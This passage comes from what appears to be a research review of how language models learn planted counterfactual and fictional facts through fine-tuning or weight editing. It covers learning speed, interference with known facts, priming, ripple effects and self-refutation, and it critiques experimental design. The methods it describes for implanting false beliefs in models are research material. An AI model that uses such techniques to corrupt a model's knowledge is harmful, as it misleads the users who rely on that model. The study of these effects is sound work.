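The most direct large comparison is *MMKU-Bench* (Fu, Du and colleagues, 2026), which tested two models that take both images and text, InternVL2.5-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. About half of its 25,792 facts were counterfactual. To make these, the researchers took questions about pictures that both models answered correctly, such as where an animal lives, and had GPT-4o replace the answer with a different one of the same kind. The rest were real facts about subjects that entered Wikipedia between February and November 2025, after both models were released. The training and test questions differed in both wording and images.

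After six epochs of full fine-tuning (training that updates all the weights), both models gave the planted answer about twice as often for overwritten facts as for unknown ones:

| Result after full fine-tuning | InternVL2.5-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Overwritten facts: planted answer given | 35.19% | 38.40% |
| Unknown facts: correct answer given | 17.44% | 18.16% |
| Overwritten facts: F1 | 11.16 | 11.82 |
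| Unknown facts: F1 | 14.38 | 14.40 |
| Overwritten facts: original answer given | 5.53% | 6.10% |

LoRA, which uses less compute and trains a small set of added weights, gave lower scores but the same order. So did three methods that trained the model to prefer the new answer over a wrong one.

The second measure in the table, F1, suggests that the models learned the unknown facts faster. The percentages count an output as correct if it contains the answer anywhere, while F1 measures the word overlap between the output and the answer, so every extra word lowers the score. A correct two-word answer in a 20-word sentence has an F1 of only 18 out of 100. F1 also gives credit for partial matches. Before training, InternVL had an F1 of 11.97 on the unknown facts but got only 5.03 per cent of them right. Training then added 2.4 points of F1 and 12.4 percentage points of correct answers. Because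 F1 depends heavily on partial matches and output length, it is weak evidence that the models learned the unknown facts faster.

Training made the models stop giving the original answer much faster than it taught them the planted one. InternVL gave the planted answer to 35 per cent of the overwritten questions and the original answer to under 6 per cent, so it gave neither to at least 59 per cent. In one example, the planted habitat was Germany and the original was Canada, but some of the trained models answered South America. This fits the gradient, which quickly lowers the probability of a dominant answer while the planted one is still improbable.

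The models had not lost the original answers, however. When Fu and colleagues made the questions multiple-choice, the models did better on unknown facts than on overwritten ones. They think the original answer, now among the options, acted as a distractor. A similar reversal occurred when they put the correct information in the untrained model's prompt. InternVL then answered 76 per cent of the unknown questions correctly but only 67 per cent of the overwritten ones.

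The advantage of overwritten facts also shrank, from 18 percentage points to 6, when the researchers trained InternVL on images and then asked about the subjects by name, without a picture. The model gave the planted answer to 19.78 per cent of questions about overwritten facts and the correct answer to 13.71 per cent of those about unknown facts. Much of the advantage therefore depended on a test that resembled the training.

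Overwriting facts damaged general ability more than training on unknown ones did. With full fine-tuning, InternVL's score on MME, a broad test of visual understanding, fell from 1688 to 499 after overwriting and to 1091 after training on unknown facts. With LoRA, it fell to 985 and 1515, respectively. The gap varied widely between tests. With full fine-tuning, the score on POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that are not in a picture, fell from 89.6 to 49.9 after overwriting but only to 82.9 after training on unknown facts. On ScienceQA, a set of science questions, it fell from 98.4 to 95.3 and 97.5, respectively. MME and POPE use yes-or-no questions, so part of their steep falls may come from the model losing the ability to answer in this format rather than the ability to see what is in a picture.

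The comparison has two serious confounds. The unknown facts are real, not fictional, and they mostly concern celebrities, films, albums and sports, while the overwritten facts mostly concern plants, animals and buildings. The gap between the two sets was wider than the differences between topics within each set. InternVL scored 33 per cent on biology, the lowest of the four overwritten topics reported, and no more than about 17 per cent on any of the four unknown ones. But none of these topics appears in both groups, so the scores do not rule out an effect of domain.

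The answers probably also differ in how easy they are to guess. For the overwritten facts, GPT-4o had to choose a short answer of the same kind as the original, which for an animal's habitat may be another country. The unknown facts include release dates and other details that are much harder to guess. The researchers did not match the answers' starting probabilities, so the planted answers in the overwritten set may have started with higher ones.

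### Why the experiments disagree

Clemente and colleagues found the opposite with text-only GPT models. Under full fine-tuning, the models needed twice as many epochs to learn conflicting facts as to learn novel ones. With LoRA and a fixed amount of training, they learned fewer conflicting facts than novel ones. The factor of two comes from a footnote without learning curves, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

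Several differences in design could explain the disagreement. Clemente and colleagues had just fine-tuned the model on the statements that their conflicting facts contradicted, so the original answers probably started with probabilities near 1. If the original answer has a probability of 0.999 and the planted one 0.0001, the gap in log-probability is ln 9,990 ≈ 9.2, compared with 6.8 for Darrieux's birthplace. Fu and colleagues required only that both models answer correctly, which a model can do with a lucky guess or a weakly held answer.

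The comparison facts also differed in difficulty. Some of Clemente and colleagues' novel facts were easy, such as Sylvan Myrthil's mother tongue, which the model can copy from the name. Fu and colleagues' unknown facts were hard because the models had to recognise a new person or film in one picture after seeing it in another. The models could already recognise the subjects of the overwritten facts. An unfamiliar subject is therefore likely to slow learning far more with images than with text, where Zhao and colleagues found little effect.

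Finally, the two groups measured different things. Clemente and colleagues trained until the model had learned the facts and compared how many epochs each kind took. Fu and colleagues stopped after six epochs, when the models still failed on most facts of both kinds, and tested the models on new wordings of the facts. The kind with the higher score after six epochs may not be the first to reach 90 per cent.

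For short text facts, the evidence favors Clemente and colleagues' result. Their models were text-only, the log-odds account predicts a delay when the original answer is strong, and the most plausible reasons for Fu and colleagues' result are specific to their images and answers. A direct test would add a third set, new facts about known entities. Comparing this set with fictional facts would show how much an unfamiliar subject slows learning, and comparing it with counterfactual facts would show the effect of conflict with the original answer.

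### Measuring speed fairly

A fair measure counts the exposures a model needs to reach a fixed margin in log-odds,

m = ln p(planted answer) − ln p(strongest rival).

The margin starts at −6.8 for Darrieux's birthplace and at −1.6 for the invented actress's. A fact counts as learned here once the planted answer is nine times as probable as any other, a margin of ln 9 ≈ 2.2. The invented actress's birthplace reaches this margin at step 4, and Darrieux's would reach it at step 8 if the illustration continued for two more steps. The margin grows by about 1 per step for both, so the counterfactual fact takes longer mainly because it starts from a lower margin, and experimenters should therefore report the starting margin.

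Comparisons that use a margin should also report the planted answer's probability, as with ranks. When the two facts reach the margin, Aberdeen has a probability of 0.75 for Darrieux but only 0.30 for the invented actress, because many weak rival answers remain for her. The planted answers should also have matched prior probabilities, and both sets need the same number of facts, batch size and spacing between exposures. The effect of an exposure takes several steps to peak, so a test directly after the update would come too early.

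Experimenters should apply the margin to paraphrases as well as to the trained wording. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on invented facts, most of which conflicted with general knowledge. One described a metal called Zorvathine that melts when it cools below −10 °C. The researchers trained the models on either the same statement in two formats or 24 varied examples, then asked new questions, such as how to make solid Zorvathine liquid.

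After training on the repeated statement, the models often stated the fact without answering the question. Lenient grading, which accepted any answer containing the relevant fact, gave scores 26 to 28 percentage points higher than strict grading. For models trained on varied examples, the difference was only 3 to 4 points. Extending the repeated training to 192 steps kept recall high but did not consistently improve the models' ability to apply the fact, so a test that used only the trained wording would have counted these facts as learned long before the models could use them.

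If experimenters leave out the facts a model never learns when they average learning times, the harder kind will look faster to learn than it is, because its slowest cases drop out. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi avoided this with survival analysis, a method from medical statistics that keeps unfinished cases in the calculation. It estimates S(t), the share of facts still unlearned after t epochs. In their experiment, the model had learned only 72 per cent of the facts after 20 epochs. Plotting S(t) separately for fictional and counterfactual facts would show whether the model learns one kind more slowly throughout or only fails to learn more of it by the end.

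Early progress can also come from learning the question format. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), a model trained on a mixture of known and unknown facts got nearly all the known training facts right within one or two epochs, while it was learning the format. It began to learn the unknown facts only after that. Experimenters can include some known facts in the training set to see when the model has learned the format, and read the learning curves for the planted facts from that point.

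## Damage to unrelated knowledge

Teaching a model new facts, whether fictional or counterfactual, can make it forget unrelated ones. In the best-known comparison, contradicting what a model had learned did far more damage than adding to it, but the experiment's design probably exaggerates the difference.

### Measuring interference

To measure interference, experimenters need a fixed set of facts that the model already knew and that are unrelated to the planted ones. They ask the same questions about these facts before and after planting. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) uses such a set to test ways of updating a model from monthly snapshots of Wikipedia. One group of questions covers facts that changed between snapshots, and a "stable set" covers facts that stayed the same. A method that learns the changes by overwriting general knowledge does well on the changed facts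 and badly on the stable ones.

A score on the fixed set can also fall for reasons that have nothing to do with the planted facts, for example because the training text looks different from the test questions. Experimenters therefore need a control run, in which they train a second copy of the model on the same amount of neutral text with the same settings. Interference is then

I = A(control) − A(planted),

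where A is the share of the fixed set that each copy answers correctly. Suppose the original model knew every fact in the set, the control copy still answers 96 per cent correctly and the planted copy 78 per cent. The interference is 18 percentage points, not 22.

The control also corrects for how experimenters choose the fixed set. They keep only facts that the model answers correctly before training, so the score can only fall, and any training may turn lucky guesses into wrong answers.

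O'Neill and colleagues note that forgetting grows with how far training moves a model's weights. In their model, 24 steps on one repeated sentence moved the weights further than 24 steps on varied examples. If counterfactual facts take longer to learn, they may do more damage simply because the extra training moves the weights further. Experimenters should therefore report the size of the weight change along with the interference.

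The fixed set should include some facts that share a relation with the planted ones, such as other people's birthplaces, and some that do not. It should leave out facts that follow from the planted ones, because a changed answer about those may be correct.

### What happened when models learned contradictions

Clemente and colleagues trained GPT-2 small first on 2,000 facts from CounterFact (the fixed set), then on 1,000 new facts that did not conflict with these, and finally on 1,000 statements that contradicted the new facts but not the fixed set. They repeated the experiment with five splits of the data.

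After the second stage, the model still answered about 93 per cent of the old facts correctly. The researchers also tried updating only the least-used neurons (single units of the network), which they identified by adding up the gradients each neuron had received in earlier training. This kept accuracy on the old facts above 98 per cent, but the model needed more neurons to learn the new facts this way.

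After the third stage, accuracy on the old facts was 18.2 per cent. The researchers also tested 10 and 100 contradictions. In the table, the first number in each cell is the percentage of old facts the model still got right, and the second is the percentage of contradictions it learned.

| Method | 10 contradictions | 100 contradictions | 1,000 contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 10.7 / 100 | 23.8 / 99.8 | 18.2 / 99.1 |
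| 8,000 neurons with the largest gradients on the new statements | 59.6 / 98.8 | 54.2 / 96.9 | 19.9 / 99.6 |
| 8,000 least-used neurons | 90.9 / 2.0 | 43.3 / 5.9 | 21.8 / 28.3 |
| ROME | 89.1 / 24.0 | 43.1 / 30.0 | 15.2 / 16.0 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 / 0 | 97.6 / 0.4 | 60.5 / 19.8 |

Clemente and colleagues write that fewer contradictions do less damage. This is broadly true except under full fine-tuning, where 10 contradictions did more damage than 100 or 1,000. The results for 10 contradictions also varied widely between splits, with a standard deviation of 8.2 points.

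A model can lose old facts while learning few or none of the contradictions. When the researchers trained only the 8,000 least-used neurons on 100 contradictions, the model learned 6 per cent of them and lost more than half of the old facts. GPT-2 XL also lost many old facts in runs where it failed to learn the contradicting ones. MEMIT's high scores for 10 and 100 contradictions mean little, because the edits changed almost none of the targeted answers.

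GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J showed the same contrast between conflicting and non-conflicting facts. GPT-2 XL kept even more of the old facts than GPT-2 small after non-conflicting training, but the researchers warn against drawing strong conclusions from this. The 2,000 facts they tracked are a much smaller share of the larger model's knowledge than of GPT-2 small's, so they could have missed damage elsewhere.

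### Is contradiction the cause?

The conflicting facts took twice as many epochs to learn under full fine-tuning, so the extra training could explain some of the damage. The extra training cannot explain all of it, because training on the conflicting facts still erased most of the old knowledge when both kinds of fact had the same LoRA settings.

The same training settings can change the weights by different amounts, because contradicting an answer the model already knows produces a larger gradient. In the earlier illustration, the first step's gradient on the scores of Danielle Darrieux's real and planted birthplaces has a length of √(0.9² + 0.999²) ≈ 1.34, compared with √(0.05² + 0.99²) ≈ 0.99 for the invented actress. A difference of about a third seems too small to turn a loss of 7 percentage points into one of about 75, although the gradient on the answer scores is only a rough guide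 to how far the weights move.

The result for 10 contradictions is the hardest to interpret, because there was no run with 10 non-conflicting facts. The researchers fully fine-tuned GPT-2 small at a learning rate (the size of each training step) of 5 × 10⁻⁴, while Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, fine-tuned an even smaller model at 3 × 10⁻⁵. At the higher rate, repeating ten sentences until the model has learned them might do severe damage regardless of their content. If each contradiction did harm by itself, 1,000 of them should also have done more damage than 10.

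The model had learned both the old facts and the contradicted ones through recent fine-tuning on short statements in the same format, so training against some of these statements may have taught it to stop giving fine-tuned answers in general. Facts from pretraining, which usually appear in many different texts, might survive better. An experiment could test this by contradicting some pretrained facts and using others as the fixed set. It would also need a control in which the third stage adds another 1,000 non-conflicting facts.

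The non-conflicting facts also appear to be CounterFact facts about real subjects, not the invented sentences that Clemente and colleagues used for their classifier. Their update experiment therefore compares contradicting real knowledge with adding to it, and provides little direct evidence about fictional facts.

The age and size of the models are less of a concern. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, used LoRA to train two recent models on 100 false answers from CounterFact. They then tested each model on previously known facts that shared no entity with the false ones. Qwen3.5-9B got 89.9 per cent of these wrong, and the larger Gemma-4-31B got 76.5 per cent wrong.

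However, 100 false answers from another collection, MQuAKE-CF, made Gemma get only 9.3 per cent of the known facts wrong, but made Qwen get 89.7 per cent wrong. Both collections consist of counterfactual changes, so the presence of contradictions does not determine how much a model loses. Zhang and colleagues did not test facts that contradict nothing for comparison, so they cannot say how much of the damage the contradictions caused.

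### New facts that contradict nothing

Before Clemente and colleagues' work, Gekhman and colleagues (2024) reported in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* that learning unknown facts makes models give wrong answers to questions they used to get right. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* reproduces this result with 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts from Wikipedia. A fact counts as known if the model answers correctly with all of several randomly chosen prompts, and unknown if it never does. The fixed set consists of other known facts about the same relations.

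Qwen 2.5 1.5B first learned the question format, and its accuracy on the fixed set peaked at 93 per cent, then fell to 78.0 per cent as it learned the unknown facts. A copy trained only on known facts finished at 95.8 per cent, so the interference was 17.8 points. Training on known facts is a stricter control than training on neutral text, because both copies practised the same kind of question.

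A repeat of the experiment with invented subjects tested three possible causes of the damage. Training might have taught the model to answer whether or not it knows the facts, the new facts might have used up limited storage, or the internal representations of new and old subjects might overlap, so that changing one disturbs the other. After learning that a city-like invented name, Bergadena, was in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the invented places had random identifiers such as Loc_fcfb42, the model forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts. Either of the first two causes should have done as much harm with identifiers as with names, so the evidence favors overlap.

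Realistic names make fictional facts more like natural ones, but they also make interference more likely. Random identifiers such as Loc_fcfb42 avoid most of the damage, but results obtained with them may not apply to facts about people or cities.

Self-distillation is one way to keep realistic names. It adds a penalty when the model's output probabilities drift from those of a frozen copy, which had been trained on the question format for one epoch using known facts. The penalty reduced the loss on the fixed set from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as without it. Training only the attention layers, which move information between words, also protected the old facts, but the model learned just 1 per cent of the new ones.

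Zucchet and colleagues found more severe damage from fictional facts. They trained a model with 44 million parameters from scratch on biographies of 64,000 invented people, each with six attributes such as a birthplace and an employer. They then fine-tuned it on biographies of new people. Within a few hundred steps, the model's knowledge of the original people collapsed, when it had still learned very little about the new ones. The collapse was worse when they added more new people.

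Mixing old biographies into the fine-tuning data, a method called replay, reduced the final loss but did not prevent the early collapse. Further training on people the model had seen only rarely caused no similar collapse, and it raised accuracy for those people from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent. The unfamiliar people, rather than the additional training itself, seem to have caused the damage.

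The new biographies did not contradict the old ones, but before fine-tuning, the model already gave confident, wrong answers about the new people, who were absent from its earlier training data. Learning the new biographies meant replacing these guesses, much as learning a counterfactual fact means replacing the original answer. Experimenters who plant fictional facts should therefore check how confident the model's guesses are.

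Zucchet and colleagues' model was trained only on biographies, which may have made it unusually fragile. By contrast, *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) reports that training on synthetic facts barely changed a model's internal representations of old knowledge. The changes were smallest for relations that did not occur in the synthetic facts. The learning rate was 3 × 10⁻⁵, as in Zucchet and colleagues' fine-tuning, so it alone does not explain why their model collapsed and the other hardly changed.

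### Hidden and erased facts

A model that gives a wrong answer may still have the right one stored. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trained a model on two groups of invented people, A and B, and then on new people whose attributes overlapped only with those of group B. The model's recall of group A collapsed, partly recovered, and then declined slowly. No biography from group A had reappeared before the recovery, so the recovered facts must have survived the collapse.

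Palit and colleagues reproduced this pattern in a simple network that represents each subject i as a vector,

kᵢ = √α μ + √(1 − α) eᵢ,

where μ is common to all subjects, eᵢ is specific to one of them, and α sets how much they have in common. The first layer turns this vector into a hidden state, hᵢ = W₁kᵢ. Training on a new fact b changes W₁ in proportion to −δ_b k_bᵀ, where δ_b is the gradient of the loss with respect to that fact's hidden state. This also moves the hidden state of an old fact a, in proportion to −(k_b · k_a)δ_b. The specific parts of two subjects are almost at right angles, so k_b · k_a is close to α. Averaged over all the new facts, the movement of h_a is therefore roughly proportional to

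−α δ̄,

where δ̄ is the average of the gradients δ_b. This expression contains nothing specific to fact a, so all the old facts move together.

If the new answers all come from one part of the vocabulary, the gradients point in similar directions and add up to a large shift, so the model favors those answers for old subjects too. If the answers come from the whole vocabulary, the gradients largely cancel out, and the model forgets only gradually.

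The recovery depends on normalization, which rescales every hidden state to the same length. Because the length is fixed, a large common shift shrinks the part that distinguishes one subject from another. Once the model has learned the new facts, correct answers depend on that part, so training reverses the shift and many old answers return. But smaller changes specific to each fact keep accumulating and cause the later decline.

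An experimenter who tests during the collapse may therefore conclude that nearly all the old knowledge is gone, while a later test of the same model may show a moderate loss. Testing the fixed set throughout training is safer. Not every model will recover by itself. In a pretrained language model, Palit and colleagues saw recovery only when the subjects of the new facts gave no clue to their answers.

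Planted answers should also be varied. Ten contradictions can have at most ten different answers, so their gradients are less likely to cancel out than the gradients from 1,000 contradictions. This might be one reason Clemente and colleagues' smallest set did the most damage, although they did not test this explanation.

### Priming

A planted fact can also do harm when the model gives its answer in unrelated contexts. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (Sun, Aksitov and colleagues, 2025) calls this priming. After training on a story that linked joy with the color vermilion, a model also used "vermilion" to describe sand, polluted water and human skin. The new word sometimes replaced an answer the model had given with high confidence before training, so priming would look like forgetting in a test of known facts.

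The researchers measured priming with prompts on the same theme as the planted text, such as "The color of the sand typically is". For a planted keyword w, the score is

S = average over prompts of P_after(w | prompt) / P_before(w | prompt).

A score of 10 means the keyword has become ten times as probable on average. A keyword that started at one in a million would still be an unlikely answer, so the researchers also sampled text from a model and confirmed that the primed words appeared more often.

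They generated 1,320 short texts, 110 for each of 12 keywords, and trained a fresh copy of the model on each one. The texts ranged from true statements to stories set in invented lands, articles that contradict well-known facts and random sequences of words. Of eight properties measured before training, the probability of the keyword in its text best predicted the amount of priming. Texts usually caused priming when this probability was below about 0.001 and caused very little when it was higher. The pattern held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. Three appearances of a text were enough to produce it, even when the text appeared only once in every 20 training batches.

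All 110 texts for a keyword share the same test prompts and therefore the same starting probabilities. The relationship still appeared within each keyword, so it must depend on how surprising the word was in the planted text and is not just a result of dividing by a small starting probability.

Priming therefore does not require a contradiction, since a fictional answer can be as improbable as a counterfactual one. In the earlier matched example, Glasgow had almost the same prior for Gazi University and the invented Durkavi University, so if priming depends on surprise, both facts should cause about the same amount. The invented city of Norvimbek, which was far less probable, might cause more than either. Experimenters who do not match the priors may mistake an effect of surprise for an effect of contradiction.

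Sun and colleagues also rewrote 48 of the texts that caused the most priming so that a related idea led up to the keyword, making it less surprising without changing the claim. For example, a text claiming that ripe bananas are vermilion now first described them as bright red-orange. The rewrites reduced the median priming score by 75 per cent in PaLM 2 and by about 50 per cent in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original texts. This intervention is better evidence that surprise causes priming than the correlation is.

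Another remedy was to cancel the largest 8 per cent of the weight changes once training had finished. In PaLM 2, this reduced priming by a median of 96 per cent and left memorisation largely intact. The researchers don't know why this works, or why surprising words spread. Priming rose together with memorisation in PaLM 2, which would fit the explanation that a model has to change more to learn a surprising word, but the two did not rise together in Gemma or Llama.

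### Which known facts suffer most

Interference affects some known facts more than others. Zhang and colleagues built a network of 432,562 facts from Wikidata, linking those that share an entity. They planted false answers and tested facts up to five links away. To limit the damage, they trained on 150 questions and answers about each false fact together with 500 about other things. Even so, each model then got wrong between 21 and 52 per cent of the facts it had known before.

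In all four models, facts with popular answers were the most likely to be lost. Zhang and colleagues define an answer's popularity as the number of facts in the network that point to it, so the United States is a very popular answer. The earlier tests for firmly known facts use the popularity of the subject instead. Similar names explained little of the damage, because the changed entity and the tested one had very similar names in less than 1 per cent of pairs. In those pairs, the model lost 63.5 per cent of the facts.

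Popular facts may be vulnerable because they share parts of the network with many others. Planting a false answer to a popular fact also changed the models' attention to closely linked entities more than planting one to an obscure fact did, but the results were mixed for more distant entities. Another possible reason is that the gradient lowers the probability of common answers more often than rare ones, since an answer such as the United States probably has some probability in many different questions.

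The researchers used their finding to protect known facts by penalizing changes in the model's answers to 100 popular facts while it learned the false ones. With the CounterFact changes, this reduced the share of known facts that Qwen lost from 89.9 to 72.1 per cent, compared with 76.4 per cent when they protected random facts. For Gemma, protecting popular facts reduced the share from 76.5 to 55.7 per cent.

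Losses this large could mean that the models had broken down altogether. Zhang and colleagues tested 50 unrelated questions to rule this out, but they do not report the scores. Until someone repeats the experiment and reports such scores, the results are better evidence about which facts are most vulnerable than about how much damage a typical counterfactual fact does. A fixed set of questions should include both popular and rare answers, since a set with only one kind would give a misleading average.

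### What contradiction adds

Fine-tuning on isolated facts is enough to cause both forgetting and priming, even when the facts don't contradict what the model already knows. Contradiction probably makes the forgetting worse. The best evidence is Clemente and colleagues' comparison, which used equal LoRA settings. Fu and colleagues' image-and-text models also lost more general ability after overwriting known facts than after learning unknown ones. Neither experiment reliably measures how much damage contradiction adds, because neither compared matched sets of fictional and counterfactual facts.

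An experimenter could train separate copies of a pretrained model on 1,000 counterfactual facts, on 1,000 fictional facts with the same answers and similar priors, and on neutral text. The experimenter would test each copy on facts from pretraining at regular intervals and plot the loss of those facts against the size of the weight change. If the curves for the two kinds of planted fact coincide, counterfactual facts do more damage only because they require larger weight changes. If the counterfactual curve shows a greater loss at the same weight change, the conflict with existing knowledge is itself harmful, and shorter or gentler training would not remove that harm.

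## Whether a planted fact fits the facts connected with it

A model can learn a counterfactual fact and keep many others that contradict it. MQuAKE-CF, a dataset of counterfactual facts and multi-step questions, moves the United Kingdom from Europe to Oceania. Zheng and colleagues point out that this makes it unclear which countries are likely to win the 2028 European Football Championship. The British teams might no longer be eligible, or they might keep playing in Europe, as Israel's team does. A model trained only on the changed sentence gets no information about football or anything else that depends on the country's location.

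Fictional facts seldom contradict anything. But they also have few connections, so experimenters can test whether a model recalls them and often little else.

### What to test

*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) sets out CounterFact's standard measures, which mostly don't test what else would have to change if the new fact were true. They test whether the new answer has become more likely than the original for the edited subject, and whether the original is still more likely for neighbouring subjects. Only the free-text prompts touch on the edit's consequences.

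RippleEdits, a later collection, tests consequences directly. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) illustrates the RippleEdits tests with a planted sibling for the musician Prince. After the edit, the model should give new answers about the profession of Prince's sibling and about the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince. Its answer about Prince's mother should stay the same. That last requirement is a convention, because if a stranger becomes Prince's sibling, one of the two probably needs a new parent, and keeping Prince's mother the same means assuming that it is the stranger.

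*KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) adds reverse questions and questions that test for leftover contradictions. For example, if Lyon becomes the capital of France, the Eiffel Tower is no longer in the capital. The table shows how the main tests apply to the two universities from the earlier example.

| Test | Gazi University, moved to Glasgow | Durkavi University, invented and placed in Glasgow |
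|---|---|---|
| Direct consequence | Which country is its headquarters in? | The same question |
| Reverse question | Which Turkish university has its headquarters in Glasgow? | Needs planted details that single it out |
| Two steps, through the new answer | Which river flows through the city where it has its headquarters? | The same question |
| Two steps, through the subject | In which city is the university where a given graduate studied? | Needs a planted graduate |
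| Facts that should stay put | When did it open? Where is the Turkish Red Crescent? | Only facts about other subjects |

Some of these questions can be asked about the fictional university because it is in Glasgow, a real city. If it were in the invented city of Norvimbek, the documents would also have to state the city's country and river.

A wrong answer to a two-step question may mean only that the model does not know the second fact. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) therefore drops MQuAKE-CF questions that the model could not answer before the edit. Experimenters should also test each step separately. If a model gives the planted answer 90 per cent of the time and knows the second fact 80 per cent of the time, they can expect a two-step score of at most about 72 per cent, provided success on one step is independent of success on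 the other.

### How connected the contradicted facts are

Zheng and colleagues estimated how firmly training text supports an original fact by counting the Wikipedia articles that mention both its subject and its answer. The United Kingdom and Europe appear together in 120,340 articles. Mozambique and Africa, which CounterFact separates by moving Mozambique to Antarctica, appear together in 34,815. The researchers compared both collections with their own, ParallelEvents, which simulates future events:

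| Collection | Pairs that appear together in at least 1,000 articles |
|---|---|
| MQuAKE-CF | 38.43% |
| CounterFact | 10.16% |
| ParallelEvents | 0.39% |

The count doesn't depend on the relation, so it includes articles that mention the United Kingdom and Europe without placing one in the other. The figure for ParallelEvents is low partly because of its design, since an invented typhoon has no Wikipedia articles. The table also shows that the United Kingdom is an extreme case, since almost 90 per cent of CounterFact's pairs fall below the threshold. A typical CounterFact edit therefore contradicts much less text.

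After counterfactual changes to highly connected pairs, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered only 17.86 per cent of questions about related facts. Zheng and colleagues write in their main text that they fine-tuned the model on the changes, but in their appendix they write that they put the changes in the prompt and asked 42 related questions about each.

On the fictional facts in ParallelEvents, ordinary fine-tuning reached only 12 per cent accuracy, whereas the best prompting methods reached about 63 per cent with the same Llama model. The counterfactual facts therefore did no worse than the fictional ones if the 17.86 per cent came from fine-tuning, but far worse if it came from prompting. The questions were also different, and 15 right answers out of 84 would give 17.86 per cent, so the result could rest on as few as two changed facts.

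In a second, more informative experiment, the same group trained Llama 3.1 8B on questions and answers about 100 counterfactual facts from a corrected version of MQuAKE. Accuracy on new questions whose answers should change as a result rose from 2 to 76 per cent, but accuracy on questions about the same or similar subjects whose answers should not change fell from 54 to 10 per cent. When the researchers added examples of facts to keep to the training data, the two scores were 77 and 52 per cent. A model can learn many consequences of a counterfactual fact without losing related facts if it is trained on examples of both answers that change and answers that do not.

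Direct weight editing gives no such guidance. Luo and colleagues applied AlphaEdit to models with between 1 and 123 billion parameters and found that edits often altered related facts that should have stayed the same, especially when the edited fact concerned a broad concept. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that ROME and MEMIT edits do not carry over to related knowledge. Both can be true because an edit can change unrelated details of a subject while failing to update the facts that depend on it. *One Mask to Rule Them All* also found that the original facts were still encoded after editing, but the edits had redirected the model's attention so that they no longer appeared in its output.

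### Stating a planted fact and then denying it

If the original fact is still in the model, it can reappear within a single response. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution*, edited Qwen 2.5 7B to give Australia as the origin of cricket. With one editing method, the model's response gave Australia as the origin at the start but England in the conclusion.

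Li and colleagues call this self-refutation. A language model acting as judge records it only if a response states the planted answer as true, explicitly denies it and does not return to it. The researchers used two kinds of question about each fact. Direct questions simply ask for the answer, with step-by-step reasoning. Adversarial ones offer the original and planted answers as options and tell the model to describe the subject as well as choose, which brings up other things it knows. The self-refutation rate is

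SRR = (facts the model states and then denies) / (facts the model states when asked directly),

so edits that never took hold do not count.

With direct questions alone, the self-refutation rate for Llama 3.1 8B ranged from 4.1 to 29.3 per cent across editing methods. With both kinds of question, it was close to 30 per cent for AlphaEdit and 47.3 per cent for AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA. The scoring rule makes these rates high, because a denial in any response marks the whole fact as self-refuting. If each response had a 5 per cent chance of containing a denial and there were eight responses per fact, 34 per cent of facts would be marked self-refuting.

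To find out whether flawed editing methods were to blame, Li and colleagues took an unedited Qwen 2.5 7B and forced its responses to begin with "The answer is" and the false answer. The model then denied that answer for 95.6 per cent of the facts. They conclude that planting isolated facts causes the problem, however good the method. This conclusion is too strong, because the unedited model had learned nothing new and a well-informed model should correct a false sentence. The result shows how strongly the original knowledge counteracts the planted answer, but a successful edit might weaken that knowledge.

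The researchers then added a short news article to the prompt for each fact. Another language model had written the articles to explain what caused each change, for example a diplomatic agreement that led to the Eiffel Tower being dismantled and moved to Rome. The rate for the unedited Qwen model fell from 95.6 to 6.6 per cent, and the rates for the edited models fell to near zero.

The articles gave a reason for the new answer, but they also stated that it was true and the old one obsolete, so the model may simply have followed the prompt. A fairer control would be an article of the same length that repeats the new answer without explaining it.

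Li and colleagues also trained models to respond as if they had read the article, without showing them the article at test time. The table compares this method with the same training without the story, on facts tested with two-step questions.

| Model and training | Self-refutation | Two-step questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, with story | 6.5% | 67.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, without story | 22.7% | 14.8% |
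| Qwen 2.5 7B, with story | 5.8% | 75.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, without story | 54.4% | 62.0% |

The story clearly helped, although this comparison still cannot separate the explanation from the extra text around the fact.

A causal story can also change what kind of fact the experimenter is planting. If workers moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the facts about its construction in Paris can all remain true, and the planted fact resembles an ordinary update. The story about cricket instead describes newly discovered documents from the 1790s, which show that the original answer was wrong, so more of the surrounding history has to be revised.

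Models seem to refute themselves less when an edit reflects a real change, even without a story. With AlphaEdit, Llama's self-refutation rate on the two-step set was 29.4 per cent for counterfactual facts and 5.4 per cent for real changes. But the models had probably seen many of the real changes in training.

A model that performs well on a planted fact's consequences can still refute the fact itself. After training with CaKE, a method that uses multi-step examples, Qwen correctly answered 80.5 per cent of three-step questions but still denied 45.1 per cent of the facts. An experiment with counterfactual facts should therefore measure both consequences and self-refutation. With a fictional fact, the model has no original answer to return to, though it might still deny that the invented subject exists.

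### Whether belief in related statements changes

Responses show what a model says, which may differ from what it represents internally. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations and estimates how strongly it treats a statement as true. The probe's direction θ is the difference between the average activations for true and for false statements,

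θ = μ(true) − μ(false),

and its estimate for a statement with activations x is σ(θ · x), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

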